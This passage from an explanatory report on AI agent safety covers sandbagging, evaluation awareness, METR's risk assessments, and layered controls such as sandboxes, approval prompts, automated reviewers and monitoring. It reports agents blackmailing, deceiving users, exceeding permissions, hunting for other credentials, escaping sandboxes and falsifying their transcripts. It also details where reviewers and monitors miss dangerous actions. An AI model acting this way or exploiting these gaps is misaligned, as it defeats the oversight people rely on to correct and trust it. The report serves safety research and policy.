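Deliberate underperformance, often called sandbagging, is harder to detect because the model appears to be trying. METR used AI to review GPT-5's written reasoning and concluded that the model was unlikely to be sandbagging (*Progress Report June-August 2025*, 2025). OpenAI's answers to a checklist made METR more confident that the results were not misleading.

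Reading a model's reasoning is useful only if the model needs to write it down. METR's *Progress Report March* (2026), which covers March to June, gives some grounds for confidence. The most capable models at four companies could not carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them out. A complicated plan to reach a particular low score would therefore probably leave traces. A simple habit of failing one kind of question might not, because it needs little planning. (As explained earlier, overconfidence can also make an agent miss the score it is aiming for.)

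Anthropic lists the possibility that its models have stronger covert capabilities than it believes among the limitations of its August report.

### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognising that it is being tested. It matters most for the claim that an agent would not do harm, because a test can measure that only if the agent behaves as it would in real use. Let r be the share of test runs in which the model concludes that it is in a test. The rate of harmful behaviour that evaluators measure is then

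measured rate = r × (rate when it suspects a test) + (1 − r) × (rate when it believes the situation is real)

In Anthropic's 2025 blackmail experiment, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 6.5% of runs where it suspected a test and 55.1% of runs where it believed the situation was real. If it had suspected a test in 90% of runs, the measured rate would have been about 11%, a fifth of the rate when it believed the situation was real. This calculation assumes that suspicion causes the difference, but some runs might have features that both reduce suspicion and make blackmail more likely.

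Tests can also overstate the risk, because a model may do more harm when it thinks its target is simulated, as in the hacking exercises.

A model's written remarks about its situation are also an incomplete measure of evaluation awareness. In the reruns of Mythos 5's worst hacking session, the model acknowledged far more often that the systems might be real when it had evidence that they were, but its behaviour hardly changed. Evaluators therefore need to vary the cues that suggest a test and compare how the model behaves, as well as count its remarks about being tested.

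XenoSpectrum reported that Anthropic and AISI disagreed about why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5. Test results like these can be hard to interpret, because better training and a model's awareness that it is being tested would both produce good behaviour in the test. If the improvement comes from awareness of the test, it may not carry over to real use.

More realistic tests would help, but they can be dangerous. AISI deliberately connected its cybersecurity exercise to the internet, and in nine of 43 runs Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI no longer connects such exercises to the internet by default, which makes its tests safer but perhaps easier for models to recognise as tests.

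In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Its main disagreement was that evaluation awareness might have weakened the alignment assessment. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, raises the related problem that it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught models to game the alignment benchmarks that companies report. A model could do this without recognising any particular test if it had learned to behave well only in the kinds of situations that benchmarks contain.

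Evaluators can also search old records for past harm, although they may miss some. Anthropic's first search for hacking exercises that had reached real companies covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed the fourth incident. Anthropic later explained that the search had left out a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, which the company identified in August while gathering records to share with METR.

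### Changes after the test

After release, operators can change an agent's harness, tools and memory without changing its weights, and each change can invalidate a different part of the safety case.

| Change after the test | Claim it can weaken | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A better harness or a larger token budget | It cannot do the harm | Tasks that it failed now fall within its reach |
| Months of stored notes | It would not do the harm | A saved procedure leads it to expose passwords |
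| A new tool or account | Safeguards would stop it | A limit on its command-line tool does not cover a new database tool |

Evaluators could retest an agent when an operator adds a powerful tool, and at regular intervals using copies of its memory from real use. Retesting after every change would be impractical because an agent's memory may change daily.

Testing a model only before release is also too late for risks inside the company, where staff may already be using the model for research. METR therefore considers periodically assessing a whole company much more promising for judging misalignment risk than assessing one model at its public release.

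### The Frontier Risk Report

METR tried this approach with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their raw reasoning, along with non-public information about how it used and monitored the models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, assesses whether agents inside the companies could have started a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It divides the evidence into means, motive and opportunity, which correspond to the three safety claims.

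- **Means.** Agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, provided that progress was cheap to check. According to METR, they were much weaker at strategic judgment, at stealth and at anticipating an opponent.
- **Motive.** On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the work or appear to have finished it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. It gave little weight to benchmarks of propensity or to staged demonstrations of misalignment.
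- **Opportunity.** The companies' monitoring systems varied in quality but caught many instances of harmful behaviour. The most advanced models also needed written reasoning for hard tasks, so METR thought that monitoring this reasoning was likely to work.

METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have made them highly robust. It judged that agents could not have hidden a large deployment from an active investigation, or kept one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR did not report finding a rogue deployment. The evidence on motive comes mostly from agents trying to finish assigned work, and an agent might start extra copies for the same reason, without wanting power.

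The finding describes agents from February and March. The models released since then are stronger, and METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

### A low-risk verdict that depends on limited ability

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the case Anthropic made in August. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think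 its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The argument that agents are safe because their abilities are limited gets weaker with each stronger model. It also depends on measurements that are becoming less informative, since METR could not set an upper limit for Mythos 5 or get a robust time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol. If agents become able to do catastrophic harm, the case for safety will have to rest on alignment and safeguards, for which the reviewers found the evidence less convincing.

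In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's separate case on automated research and found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that catastrophic risk from this source was very low. METR had much more access to internal data for its November review. That review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

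### How independent the evaluators are

METR accepts no payment for these assessments, but it lists OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI among the companies that have given it access to models and tokens for the work. The companies have also had varying rights over what METR publishes.

| Assessment in 2026 | What METR could see | The company's rights |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, May | Internal models and non-public information from four companies | Could withdraw silently or redact its own information, but not veto the public report |
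| GPT-5.6 Sol, June | The model, its raw reasoning and some company information | Had to approve the text |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September | Included ten business days of access to the model | Could review and edit METR's draft |
| Misalignment review, October | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Could veto or redact; redacted nothing |
| Automated research review, November | The private risk report and extensive other data | Could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had |

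METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol on the informal understanding that OpenAI would check the results only for confidential information, and it reports that OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, so METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

METR acknowledges limits in the Frontier Risk Report. Companies could withdraw without this being disclosed, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and then left. METR mentioned redactions publicly only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. Because it needed good working relationships with the companies, it also sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between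 companies.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to Anthropic and has too few staff, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. The essay quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those companies' staff. Gyges was responding to a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to give outside evaluators such as METR access similar to an employee's, which Amodei compared to the role of supervisors inside banks.

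These ties would tend to make METR more lenient, so its criticisms are stronger evidence than its reassurances. It has published serious criticisms of Anthropic's reports, which suggests the ties have not silenced it. But Gyges is still right about authority, because a bank supervisor can compel a bank to act, while METR can only publish what it finds.

### Staff doubts about stronger models

Some people close to the newest models are more worried than the published assessments would suggest. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), a November report for the news outlet Axios, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. The sources said that many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be safely released, and that these models have been difficult or impossible to contain or control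 in internal tests. They also said the models' written reasoning is becoming less reliable, which would weaken one of METR's main reasons for thinking that monitoring would work.

The sources are anonymous, "many" is not an exact number, and worried employees may be more likely to talk to a reporter. The sources also disagree, with some thinking the problem is fixable and others wanting the companies to stop training new models. But these employees may have seen stronger models than any in METR's published evaluations, so those evaluations do not refute their concerns.

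OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Staff at both companies are debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. That would keep the models away from outside criminals, but the developers' own systems would still be exposed. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". If a company tested models only before public release, it would never test those it kept for internal use.

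## Limits on what an agent may do

Evaluations estimate how likely an agent is to do harm, but preventing harm requires limiting what the agent can do while it works. Suppose Tomas asks an agent to free up space in his company's cloud storage. The agent finds a folder named "invoices-old" that nobody has opened for a year and writes a command to delete it, but the company has to keep those invoices for the tax office. Seven layers of control could stop the deletion or repair the damage.

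| Layer | What it sees | What it can stop | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's refusal | The context | Anything the model recognises as wrong | The model thinks the folder is useless |
| Tools | The tool call | Anything for which the agent has no tool | A command line can do almost anything |
| Credentials | The account and its request | Anything the account may not do | The account has too many rights, or the agent finds another |
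| Isolated environment | File and network requests | Anything outside the boundary | A flaw opens the boundary, or the job needs real files |
| Approval | The proposed command | Whatever the reviewer rejects | The reviewer approves out of habit or lacks information |
| Monitoring | Actions, reasoning or internal activity | Later steps, after an alarm | The alarm comes too late, or nobody responds |
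| Reversal and shutdown | Files, backups and running jobs | Permanent loss and further damage | Some actions have no undo |

### Limits that hold whatever the model believes

Only the first layer is inside the model, and it wouldn't help Tomas, because the agent's context contains nothing to show that the invoices matter. The other layers act on the tool call after the model has written it. If the agent's account can read files but not delete them, the storage service rejects a delete command whether the agent made a mistake, followed planted instructions or wanted to destroy the records, so the limit doesn't depend on the agent's goodwill or self-knowledge.

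Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous: it is too eager to finish, it misjudges how much an action will affect, an outsider has hijacked it, or it has a goal of its own. The defence in all four cases is to block the action.

An outside limit works only if the agent can't get around it. The agent that destroyed PocketOS's data used a token from an unrelated file. In an incident from Anthropic's log, an agent that hit a login error began searching settings files for other tokens. Agents can also grant excessive access. When someone at Anthropic asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, it chose a role with full administrative control, and an automated reviewer caught the mismatch.

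Replacing a general tool with a narrow one can be safer still. Tomas could give the agent a tool that only moves files to an archive. The agent would free up less space, but at worst he would have to search the archive for files it moved by mistake.

### Isolation and its cost

In an isolated environment, or sandbox, Tomas's agent would work on a copy of the storage and could delete only the copy.

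The protection is strong until the boundary fails. OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in July 2026 through an unknown software flaw, and a configuration error left Anthropic's hacking exercises connected to the internet. Both boundaries depended on people having built them correctly rather than on the model's judgment.

Isolation also makes agents less useful. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new ability, and any job that needs the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. It does not say how much work is lost. The closest measurement is for CaMeL, the defence against planted instructions, which lowered the share of test tasks completed by seven percentage points. But CaMeL restricts the flow of data, so a sandbox could have a larger or smaller effect.

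Isolation also postpones part of the problem, because Tomas wants space in his real storage and somebody eventually has to apply the agent's changes there. But he can then review one list of deletions instead of dozens of separate commands.

### Why permission prompts catch so little

Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked its user before running a command or changing a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of these requests. Most commands are harmless, so this figure alone is weak evidence of how carefully users read the requests. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, so they evidently do object when a request seems worth reading. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off.

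To find out how many dangerous commands people catch, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command that would not run even if approved. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than Tomas would. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful. The decline over a session looks like fatigue, although the people who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Either way, a person who approves every step is a much weaker safeguard than the word "approval" suggests. One question listing every folder due for deletion would probably get more of Tomas's attention than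 40 questions about single commands.

### Automated reviewers

Since August, new Claude Code sessions on most subscription plans have used an automated reviewer instead. Anthropic calls this auto mode.

1. Actions that only read files, and edits inside the project folder, go ahead without review.
2. For anything else, a second language model sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't see the agent's own remarks, which might talk it into approving, or the tool results, which might contain planted instructions.
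3. This model gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt.
4. If it blocks the action, it looks again and reasons through the decision.
5. If it still objects, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person takes over.

The reviewer would probably block Tomas's deletion, because he never named the folder and the command is destructive. But it can't see what the folder contains, so it would also block the deletion if the folder held only rubbish.

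Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real tool calls by its staff. The quick check alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and adding the second look reduced this to 0.4%. But on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, the second look raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rate with both checks could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

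*Measuring the Permission Gate*, an outside test, found much less favourable results, with the reviewer missing 81% of the dangerous actions across 128 scenarios in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope was not. The table compares this with Anthropic's results, which come from different versions of the reviewer.

| Test cases | Number | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 5.7% |
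| Clearly dangerous commands from the study of testers | 1,053 | 11% |
| Real actions that went beyond the user's request | 52 | 17% |
| Scenarios with unclear permission | 128 | 81% |

The reviewer is good at judging whether an action is dangerous but bad at judging whether the user agreed to it. Anthropic found the same pattern in its own data. In most of the misses it examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but misinterpreted something the user said as consent. For example, it took "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) as permission to overwrite the project's history. Some of the 81% is because the agents made risky changes by editing files inside the project, and those edits never reach the reviewer.

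Even a reviewer with a false-alarm rate of 0.4% will mostly block harmless actions if dangerous ones are rare. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous. Out of 10,000 actions, the reviewer would stop about eight of the ten dangerous ones and 40 harmless ones, so five blocks in six would be mistakes. This is tolerable if a mistaken block only makes the agent retry once. If every block went to a person, that person would soon start approving actions without checking them.

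Adding a person to the reviewing program also helps less than one might hope. In the study of testers, people caught 13.6% of all the dangerous commands, but only six of the 116 that the program missed, or 5%. Cases that were hard for the program were also hard for people, so the two together would have caught 89.6%, against 89.0% for the program alone. For the same reason, multiplying the separate miss rates of several layers does not show how safe they are together.

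The evidence from real use also favours the reviewer, though less decisively. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, against 2.4% in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions. It reports in *Running auto mode in production* that Claude now works nine times longer between them. The company still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems, and when it introduced auto mode, it advised users to run it in isolated environments.

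### Monitoring what an agent writes and computes

Unlike approval, which happens before an action, monitoring continues throughout the work and can detect a pattern that no single command reveals. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines the monitorability of an AI system as how well people can tell, from its actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. AISI warns that many of the techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood.

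The usual way to monitor an agent is to have software read its tool calls and written reasoning. If Tomas's agent was about to delete a folder of invoices and wrote that they were "probably" unneeded, the monitor could pause the deletion or alert him. An alert that arrived a minute after the deletion would be too late for those invoices, but it could let him stop the agent before it deleted the next folder.

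Monitoring has more time to catch a harm that develops slowly. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's report on the July incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI states that its current monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but that the monitor was not running at the time. OpenAI is judging its own product in hindsight. Still, the incident is poor evidence for the claim that it disproved monitoring, which Henry attributes to the physicist Barak Shoshany.

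The incident that METR investigated shows a weakness in relying on records. The agents believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and researched ways to fake, edit or delete them. METR found small falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated and could not rule out having missed better forgeries. An operator should therefore keep the log somewhere the agent cannot write to.

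Written reasoning may also become less informative. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic is therefore working on monitors that read a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a context.

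*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one such tool, which turns activations into ordinary language. It uses two copies of the model under study. The first writes a description of a set of activations, and the second tries to reconstruct the activations from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about what the model was computing. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool revealed cases in which the model internally represented its situation as a test but did not mention this in its output. The researchers checked these findings with other methods.

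The training rewards reconstruction and does not directly reward a true or readable description, so a sentence could help the second copy reconstruct the numbers and still mislead a person. Simpler detectors check for only one thing. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from Goodfire, a company that sells tools of this kind, describes an internal signal that accompanies cheating and detectors that check for it as a model works.

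According to Lindsey, Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Only whoever runs the model can use them. Tomas uses a model over the internet, so he receives its text but not its activations.

### Undoing an action or stopping the agent

If the first six layers fail, Tomas can still recover the folder from a backup, unless the agent deleted that too, as happened at PocketOS. A hosting company can also keep deleted data for a day or two before erasing it, so that the customer has time to cancel the deletion.

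Limits that apply before an agent acts matter most when the action cannot be reversed. A bank can often recover a disputed card payment, but nobody can recall a cryptocurrency transfer once the network has confirmed it. An agent might therefore archive files without asking but need approval for every cryptocurrency transfer.

An operator can shut down an ordinary agent without its cooperation, because the model takes its next step only when the harness sends it a context. Stopping the harness therefore stops the agent, but not copies running elsewhere, and jobs the agent has already started may continue. In another case from inside Anthropic, Claude tried to end processes across roughly 2,000 groups of programs and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of GPUs. The automated reviewer blocked the commands. Otherwise, an engineer would have had to cancel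 the queue as well as stop Claude. Withdrawing the agent's credentials at the same time is safer, because it also stops any program the agent has left running under its account.

### A short list of treatments in Utah

Utah's pilot with the company Nolla Health combines several of these layers. Bruce's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) reports that the state allowed Nolla's AI to write first prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review. The system is narrower than a coding agent. It uses facial photographs and structured medical data, and can choose only from treatments approved in advance (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). It serves only adults, offers only treatments applied to the skin, and does not cover severe acne.

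| Stage | Patients | When a physician checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | Before each prescription goes to the patient |
| 2 | 500 | Afterwards, every day |
| 3 | Later patients | Afterwards, every week, on a sample |

The short list rules out a dangerous drug whatever the model predicts, but the system can still pick the wrong cream or mistake another skin condition for acne. The first stage should reveal common errors but could easily miss rare ones. If an error affects one patient in 200, the chance that it never occurs among the first 100 patients is 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 61%. For the 500 patients in the second stage, the chance is about 8%, but in that stage the physician finds the error after the patient has the prescription. That delay may be acceptable for a skin cream but would not be for a drug that can kill with one dose.

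Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations in real cases. The figure doesn't measure how serious the other cases were. In Utah's earlier pilot with the company Doctronic, which covers renewals of 192 drugs for chronic conditions, physicians review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*.

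Nolla's limits are also legal obligations under the state's contract. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) allows the company to provide only the services in its approved proposal, and every party must sign any change. The company may not use its terms of service to disclaim liability for medical harm. The contract lasts 12 months and waives no federal law. The law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that this leaves open whether the system is a medical device that needs federal approval.

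In November, the same office published a draft law with a stricter idea of oversight. As Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes it, meaningful review requires a licensed clinician to assess the specific output for the specific patient before it reaches them, with authority to change or reject it. Five practices do not count:

- checking only a sample
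- reviewing a decision that the patient has already received
- making sure that the software worked or the paperwork has no gaps, without judging the decision
- treating a clinician's silence as approval
- leaving the review to a clinician who is too overloaded, rushed or poorly informed to judge each case

By this standard, only the first stage of Nolla's pilot could include meaningful review. The draft would still permit the later stages, but only under an agreement with the state like the one Nolla has. It would also let patients bring malpractice suits against whoever controls such a system, as they could against a health care provider. The last item on the list fits the testers in Anthropic's study well, who after 50 prompts caught one in 20 dangerous commands.

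### Controls outside the user's hands

Tomas may configure his agent badly or intend harm, so the companies whose services the agent uses have to set some of the limits. Each company sees a different part of what the agent does.

The model provider receives every context the agent sends. It can filter requests or close accounts, as Anthropic did when it banned 832 accounts for hacking. But it sees only what passes through its service, and the hackers in the 2025 espionage campaign hid their purpose by splitting the work into harmless-looking jobs. Someone who runs an open-weight model has no provider to intervene.

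A cloud host can see which commands an account runs but usually not why. It can offer access tokens with narrow permissions, delay deletions and suspend a customer. These measures work with any model, including one that the customer runs privately.

A payment company sees the amount and the recipient, so it can cap spending or hold an unusual transfer, but it can't tell whether the customer wanted the purchase. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in 2025, addresses this with a mandate, a digitally signed record of what the user has authorised. If Tomas signed a mandate for up to €200 of extra storage, a seller or payment company could reject a €2,000 order even if the agent had concluded that he wanted it. The mandate would not stop the agent from buying €200 of storage that he didn't need.

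All of these companies can act more precisely if they know they are dealing with an agent and who owns it. If the agent uses Tomas's login to delete the invoices, the host's log will show that Tomas deleted them. A separate identity for the agent would make the log accurate, allow the host to give the agent fewer rights than Tomas has, and let Tomas cancel the agent's access without losing his own.

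### Binding duties

No major law yet sets general limits on agents as such. The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems mainly by what people use them for. An agent that screens job applicants is high-risk, for example, while one that tidies cloud storage normally isn't. Providers of high-risk systems must build in automatic logging and ways for a person to understand, override and stop the system. Organisations that use these systems must assign competent people to oversee them, and must keep any logs they control for at least six months.

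These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026).

The Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Developers of the most powerful models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. These duties affect agents through the models they use, but leave the choice of tools and permissions to whoever deploys the agent.

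California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also applies to developers. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places most of its duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework, and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Such incidents include a loss of control that causes death or injury. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

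An agent that deleted a company's invoices would meet neither description, so Tomas would have to rely on older law, such as the law governing his contract with the supplier. If the invoices contained Europeans' personal data, the EU's data protection law would also require him to have suitable security, including the ability to restore the data after an accident, whether an agent or an employee caused it.

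### Standards and guidance

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began an AI Agent Standards Initiative in early 2026. It covers agents' security, their identity, and the protocols they use to work with other systems. NIST has also proposed a practical project on how organisations should identify agents and control what they are authorised to do. NIST's standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them, although customers and courts sometimes treat them as evidence of reasonable care.

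Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, is also voluntary, but it gives more direct advice on the layers described here. It recommends that organisations assess the risks before deployment and limit an agent's tools, data access and autonomy accordingly. It also says they should name the people responsible, require approval at important points such as irreversible actions, test and monitor the agent, and tell users what it can do. The framework advises organisations to check whether human oversight stays effective over time. Without such checks, a company could have a person review every action and not notice that the reviewer rejects only one dangerous command in 20.
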